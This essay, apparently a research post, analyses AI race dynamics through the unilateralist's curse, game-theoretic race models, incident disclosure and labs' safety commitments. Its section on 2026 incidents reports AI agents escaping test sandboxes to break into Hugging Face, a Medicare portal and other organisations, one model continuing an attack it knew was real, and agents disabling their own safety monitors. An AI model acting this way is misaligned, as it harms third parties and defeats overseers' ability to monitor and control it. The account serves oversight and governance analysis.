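*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In one of its examples, twenty countries each have the technology to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. This can happen even if all twenty governments want only what is best for the world.

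Something similar happened in Australia in 1859, when a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that launching a certain AI system would be harmful, and let *p* now stand for the chance that any one developer wrongly approves the launch. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them launches is

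1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the danger and launching a harmful system, the chance that at least one does so is 5 per cent with one developer, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten. With 14 developers, a harmful launch is slightly more likely than not.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of people's errors. Each actor's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. A harmful step looks beneficial to anyone who overestimates its value by more than the harm. If the harm equals a typical error (one standard deviation), each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of approving the step, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half. Each actor's chance falls to 5 per cent when the harm is about 1.6 times a typical error.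 The curse is therefore worst where people are very unsure of the consequences, as they are with highly capable AI.

As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. A larger AI industry may therefore know more in total and still be more likely to include a company that is badly wrong and free to act.

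Most product launches are less dangerous than this because a company can usually withdraw a bad product. Bostrom and colleagues find that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo a step, although undoing it still takes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when one actor can spoil a good plan. If a safety measure works only when every developer adopts it, a single developer that underestimates its value can defeat it by not adopting it.

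### When developers make the same mistake

The 40 per cent figure for ten developers assumes that their errors are independent. Developers that read the same research and run similar tests will probably make some of the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance of a harmful launch would fall back to 5 per cent. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 23 per cent.

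When any developer can launch alone, shared errors make a harmful launch less likely, but they also make second opinions less useful. Suppose five developers would each wrongly approve a harmful launch 5 per cent of the time, and they agree to launch only if a majority approve. If their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly approve a harmful launch only about once in 860 cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 5 per cent of the time, as often as a single developer.

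Sharing estimates helps a great deal when errors are independent. In the earlier case, where the harm is as large as a typical error, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five actors will go ahead if each decides alone. If they pool their estimates and act on the average, the typical error shrinks by a factor of √5 and the chance drops to about 1.3 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why pooling information may be impractical. It takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and the information may be dangerous to spread. People also often still disagree after seeing all the same facts.

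### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to counter the unilateralist's curse. Under this principle, people who act for the common good where the curse applies should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel it.

A developer could apply the principle without consulting anyone. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a developer could ask how good a launch would be if every other capable developer had considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a lone actor should take any step it estimates is worth more than zero, but each of two actors should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four should require at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people can seldom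 do this calculation.

A simpler option is for developers to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what they do. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or each act on how they think such a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together. National laws are less help with a worldwide risk, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it, so the curse applies to countries as well as companies.

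Deferring to the group does harm when the group is too cautious. Suppose a launch would be good for the world, but each of five developers has a 60 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If they act independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will launch. Under majority rule, the chance falls to 32 per cent, so the people who would have benefited usually lose out.

Bostrom and colleagues take this cost seriously. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers to the press and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents their contemporaries opposed, and Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist’s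 “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, cites this admission in arguing against them.

They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that earlier societies were too deferential for other reasons, so a tendency to act alone may have helped them. These points don't prove that the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. The principle is easier to defend for a launch that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because an overcautious group can change its mind later. Even then, people may die during the delay, as Bostrom's argument about ageing and disease implies. A rule that developers should wait for one another's agreement should not stop their employees from warning the public, since Ellsberg's case supports whistleblowing much more than launching.

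### Why a sincere estimate may be too hopeful

Nothing so far has required developers to be biased. If they lean towards optimism, the danger is greater.

Developers are likely to be optimistic partly because of how people enter the field. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote restricted to those with that ability would favour the project. If 100 groups consider building a harmful technology, and each has the 16 per cent chance of error from the earlier example, about 16 will mistakenly conclude that it is beneficial and start building it. A poll of only those groups would show unanimous support, even though about 84 others had decided against building it.

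Several leaders of frontier developers signed the 2023 letter on the risk of extinction, so they evidently did not enter the field because they thought AI was harmless. They may instead be unusually confident that they can handle the danger, or that they will handle it better than a rival would. This optimism is harder for outsiders to spot, because people who have it can still warn about AI sincerely and often.

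Money could also bias developers toward concluding that a system is safe, because they can then sell it, whereas finding it dangerous means more work and less revenue. Even if nobody lies, staff may look harder for flaws in a worrying test result than in a reassuring one.

Still, developers sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident described below, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic raised its risk rating when it released new models in September. These examples are evidence that commercial interest does not dictate every judgement, though they do not show how often it changes the outcome when the decision is close.

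People may also be reluctant to find fault with work they have put effort into, as Saunders said of engineers who have spent years on a system. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a partial counterexample. In 1939 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. His motives were good throughout, but by the time he changed his mind, others could continue without him.

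Even a modest shared bias makes a mistaken launch much more likely. Suppose each developer would wrongly approve a launch 5 per cent of the time. If every developer's estimate is too favourable by half a standard deviation, that figure rises to about 13 per cent. The chance that at least one launches then rises from 23 to 49 per cent with five developers, and from 40 to 74 per cent with ten. Pooling their estimates would reduce the random errors but leave the shared bias unchanged. To correct it, developers would need the views of people who do not share their reasons for optimism.

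### Three failures in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, got into other organisations' computers. None was a catastrophe, but they tested how well the two companies noticed that something had gone wrong and how quickly they told anyone.

The most serious incident occurred in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they reached the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

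OpenAI had received warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI fixed the internal system the agents had been misusing, then resumed testing without understanding how much the agents had been communicating.

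Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. A separate security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own network, and it connected the two events the next day. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it got in touch to cancel some credentials and learned that somebody had already cancelled them. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

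This looks like a failure of competence. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also clarified who can stop a run, and staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

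The outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, could say little about the missed warnings. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's response to the early signs therefore comes from OpenAI.

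OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The models mostly assumed that the systems they found were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

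Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic promised to monitor its test records more continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously, and it began discussing an outside review with METR.

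Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This conclusion is convenient for a company that sells the models, but the false information Anthropic gave the models does support it. The best evidence against it is also in Anthropic's account: in four runs, the older model Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and did not stop.

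In the third case, on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message the following afternoon.

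Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, give them regular updates, monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

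| Incident | Time before the developer identified it | Time from then until it told the victim | Time from then until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | About 1 day | About 1 day for OpenAI's role; Hugging Face had already announced the attack |
| Anthropic's three breaches | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 6 weeks, when the Australian prime minister announced it |

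Both companies turned off their usual safeguards to measure what their models could do, and both relied on a test environment that they wrongly believed was isolated. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. If these developers had voted in the spring on whether such tests were safe, they would probably have approved them, because they were making the same assumption. Sharing information worked better. After OpenAI disclosed its failure, Anthropic took two days to find incidents that it had missed for about three months.

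### How much credit does disclosure deserve?

A company that reports its own failures gives the public some reason to believe in its good faith, and more reason if it could have kept them quiet. Suppose the public thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer is candid. A candid developer would disclose 90 per cent of the incidents that nobody else had noticed, and a less candid one would disclose 30 per cent. After such a disclosure, the chance that the developer is candid rises to 75 per cent. If the victim has already noticed the incident, both kinds of developer will probably admit it, so the disclosure is much weaker evidence.

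By this standard, Anthropic deserves more credit for its disclosure than OpenAI does for admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and might have traced it to OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's victims, as far as Anthropic could tell, had noticed nothing. But Anthropic was under some pressure too, because OpenAI's announcement had given journalists and regulators a reason to ask other developers whether the same thing had happened to them.

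In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported a breach that might otherwise have stayed secret, but it waited at least 29 days to do so. On 26 August it published its account of the Hugging Face incident and promised to keep sharing what it learned. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and it did not tell Australia for another fifteen days. Kwon's explanation may well be true, since people often want to be sure of the facts before delivering bad news, but in the meantime Services Australia could not fix a weakness that nobody had told it about.

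Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public has no way of knowing what companies leave out. Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, support a bill to license outside verifiers. They credit OpenAI and Anthropic for coming forward, but believe that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents otherwise. They overstate this in the case of Hugging Face, which announced the attack before OpenAI did, but the evidence supports them on Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare portal.

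The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how safe it is. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents. The careful one finds 50 and reports 40 of them, while the careless one finds 10 and reports 5. The careless developer appears eight times safer. If customers and legislators judge safety by these totals, developers will learn not to look for incidents.

OpenAI has been investigating misaligned activity by its agents and had notified over 100 organisations of it by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the review could take months and that Hugging Face was the most severe case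 found so far. Honesty could explain the review, but so could legal pressure, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

Later disclosures suggest OpenAI was getting faster at noticing problems. On 20 October it reported that agents had disabled or removed safety monitoring during two internal coding jobs earlier that month. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they occurred. But the monitoring had not automatically stopped the agents, and NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* quotes the company as saying it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior".

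Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. Such a law could have shortened the month between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and its email, but it would not have helped in the weeks before that, when OpenAI did not know there was anything to report.

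## Can a developer hold back while its rivals go ahead?

A developer may judge a danger correctly and sincerely want to avoid it, and still go ahead because it expects a less careful rival to win if it waits. Several models show when competition has this effect and when it does not.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk then depends only on the winner's level of safety, because its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

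A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and there is no disaster. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, and its chance of winning safely rises to 0.9 × 59.5, or about 53.6 per cent. The other team has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of a safe win from 25 per cent to 23.8. At 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team is half as likely to win safely as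 it was at the start.

With *n* teams, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = μ/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is then

1 − μ/(*en*)

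If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are some of the results:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Capability range (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
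| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually increase the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Enmity between teams also increases it by making defeat worse. The danger falls when skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

Information raises the danger because it shows teams when they would gain by cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 takes only a fifth of full precautions, because taking more would give the second team a reason to cut its own precautions and try to overtake.

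A developer can have high enmity (*e*) in this model without malice, like the one Saunders described, which takes risks to keep a worse rival from winning. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. That amounts to a low *e* towards careful rivals, but the promise did not cover careless ones.

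### What the result depends on

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that the race has a finish line, and that each team chooses its precautions only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster would be equally bad for every team.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggest that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead rather than a race with a finish line, and note that companies entering a market late often do better than the first. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't compete by cutting safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make safety failures expensive in established industries. The race to the bottom is therefore partly a result of weak rules,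 which governments can change.

If developers can watch and respond to one another, racing may even be self-defeating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers know how to make safe, rises at a steady rate *g*, while a firm racing at full speed advances at a rate of 1. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

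Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster, the effective hazard. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these thresholds, the firms can sustain either racing or restraint.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9. Two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16 per cent more if both kept to the safe pace than if both raced. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, when the rival is set on racing, a firm with a slight lead earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing too. Two firms that both prefer restraint may therefore race because each expects the other to. If safety research speeds up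 to *g* = 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to support restraint.

These firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh observe that restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else. Between the two limits, a firm will hold back if it believes its rival will, and good intentions could make a real difference there.

When firms can hide new models for a time, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Between the limits, restraint therefore lasts only if firms cannot hide their models for long. Openness brings no such benefit in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, because the teams there cannot react to what they learn about each other's precautions.

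Openness does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops. Both race until disaster strikes if trust is low, while two rational firms almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather the other stopped first.

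*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) offers a more hopeful model, in which shared safety work becomes more valuable as more developers take part, so developers can do better by cooperating than by going alone. This result requires affordable checks and credible penalties for cheating. Young only sketches the proof.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that developers will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. This could happen in an extreme version of Grace's example, where a rival is certain to run the same risk anyway. Waiting then prevents nothing, so the size of the catastrophe hardly affects the choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a leader that slows down does reduce the danger. The models differ mainly on whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer, which depends on how far ahead that developer is.

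### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Some people who think the race is dangerous conclude that they should join it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that if Anthropic did not build powerful AI, either humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would end up with it, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals start competing on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

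There is a serious argument for a careful company to keep developing powerful AI. Many companies and several governments want the technology, so it would probably be built even if one company held back. A careful company with a leading model can study dangers that don't appear in weaker systems, and legislators are more likely to listen to it. It can also put pressure on its rivals. Amodei says that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

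Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that always takes full precautions, but their model can include one. The first row below is the two-team race described earlier. All the teams have the same range of capability.

| Competitors | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two hostile teams | 50% |
| One hostile team and one careful team | 12% |
| Two hostile teams and one careful team | 50% |
| Three hostile teams | 67% |

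A careful company greatly reduces the danger if it takes a careless one's place. The remaining hostile team still wins two-thirds of the time, but it faces less pressure and raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. If the careful company is an extra competitor, it wins only about 4 per cent of the time, and the two hostile teams cancel out that small benefit by cutting their precautions slightly further. If it gradually starts to behave like the others, everyone would have been safer without it.

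These figures leave out safety research and influence over rules, which are two of the main reasons for joining the race. A company that found a cheap way to make every team's system safer could do far more good than its chance of winning suggests.

### Three objections and the replies

A careful company may speed up the race it hopes to improve. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its "race to the top", which encourages others to do both. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. But thezvi notes, and Amodei admits, that a company can set a good example from second place, which weakens the case for leading. A company slightly behind the leader could still influence standards and study very capable systems, though it might struggle more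 to attract money and staff.

Every competitor can make the same argument. If five companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Governments can use the argument too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to slow down its competitors without restraining its own AI development. Amodei doesn't hold this view, since he wants binding rules for American companies, but he shares the fear that an authoritarian state will build advanced AI first. Defenders of a careful company can fairly reply that the argument may be true of one company even if others misuse it. But outsiders then need evidence of which company that is, and a company's opinion of itself is poor evidence.

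The strongest objection to a careful company joining the race is that its reason for joining also justifies each further step needed to stay in. If rivals will build dangerous systems anyway, pausing loses the company some of its influence and seems to prevent nothing. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

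Supporters can reply that a pause gives the leading company time to improve its safeguards, and that rivals may follow. But a company that means to stay in front can pause only for about as long as its lead lasts. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, strongly criticizes Amodei's plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He thus accepts part of the argument for staying ahead, but only after trying for an agreement.

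### Attempts to slow down together

Developers had been saying for some time that they would rather slow down together than alone. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

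In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

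Amodei's September essay went further and called for developers to improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI were among the leaders who agreed.

Acting on this agreement was much harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. The White House did not want to lose its edge over China. Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would hold off that year while it worked on safety.

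Some proposals concerned joint checks more than speed. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Those talks had begun before Amodei's essay. Musk wanted American and leading Chinese companies to test each other's models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves, and said companies should have to fix the faults testers find.

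Anthropic then decided on its own to postpone pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

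Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed federal legislation, saying only law could ensure widespread compliance. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligent system could exceed human intelligence.

Critics doubted that Anthropic had given up much. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or could check when training began. Anthropic had also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading. The blog's author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's prospectus mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay went further than a pledge Anthropic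 made earlier in the year, which applied only if every rival slowed down too.

### Five conditions for cooperation

The events of 2026 can be compared with the five conditions that Askell and colleagues say make cooperation more likely:

1. *High trust*: each developer is confident that the others will cooperate.
2. *Shared upside*: developers gain a lot if they all cooperate.
3. *Low exposure*: a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
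4. *Low advantage*: a developer gains little by racing while the others cooperate.
5. *Shared downside*: developers do badly if nobody cooperates.

Whether a developer does better by holding back depends on both how likely its rival is to hold back and how much the developer would gain by racing if the rival did. Suppose holding back is worth 4 to a developer if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when 4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one half. But if racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5, racing is always the better choice, even when the developer is certain that its rival will hold back.

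Among frontier developers in late 2026, shared upside looks the strongest of the five. Their leaders and many of their employees have said a joint slowdown would be better than a race. Shared downside holds for a disaster that would destroy the whole industry, but it is weaker for disasters that mostly hurt other people and for developers that think the danger is small.

A developer seems to risk little by delaying briefly but a lot by delaying for long. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it became known that the company had postponed training, though index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Its prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A delay of a few weeks evidently did not frighten them, but a year's pause would put Anthropic well behind any rival that kept going.

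Low advantage is the condition furthest from being met. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because one can overtake the others by refusing to slow down. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, even a short lead could grow quickly, which would increase the reward for breaking an agreement.

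Trust is also weak, although it may have improved. In September, rivals who seldom agreed supported the same goal, and Askell and colleagues argue that trust can lead to more trust when companies show what they are doing. But if nobody can verify that a company has delayed training, its rivals have little reason to delay theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI both support giving outside evaluators access to each company, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

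A law with effective penalties would improve several of these conditions. A careful American developer would lose less by holding back if its American rivals had to do the same, and it would not have to trust them as much. But the law would not bind developers in China, and the Trump administration does not accept that AI is as dangerous as the companies claim.

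## Have AI developers kept safety promises that were costly to keep?

Companies can slow down together only if each keeps its word once doing so has become burdensome. Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and by the end of 2026 some of those promises had begun to cost them money, delay their work or restrict what they could do.

A kept promise is weak evidence of good intentions if almost any company would have kept it. Suppose the public thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is sincere rather than just keeping up appearances. If a promise requires little sacrifice, a sincere company might keep it 95 per cent of the time and an insincere one 90 per cent. Seeing it kept then raises the chance that the company is sincere to only 51 per cent. If a promise requires a large sacrifice, a sincere company might keep it 70 per cent of the time and an insincere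 one 10 per cent. Seeing that promise kept raises the chance to about 88 per cent, and seeing it broken lowers it to 25 per cent. Outsiders can draw these conclusions only if they can tell whether the company did what it promised, and often they cannot.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Breaking these promises carried no penalties, and the White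 House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point if this material showed that the company had done what the indicator required. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

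The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed that September averaged 45. The averages conceal large differences between one promise and another:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
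|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Test for every kind of risk on the agreed list | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
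| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises that every company kept were very cheap. A company that sells AI models wants to tell people what they can do, and all 16 met the requirement to join a forum through their membership of a single government-run consortium. Good security is much more expensive. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored nothing. (Wang and colleagues also print a figure of 22.9 per cent, but that cannot be right. The other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 20.8.)

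Cost doesn't explain all of the results. Offering rewards to people who report flaws is cheap for a large company, and companies have little reason to keep such an offer secret, yet half of the companies scored zero on it. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several companies got full marks only because they made no such models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

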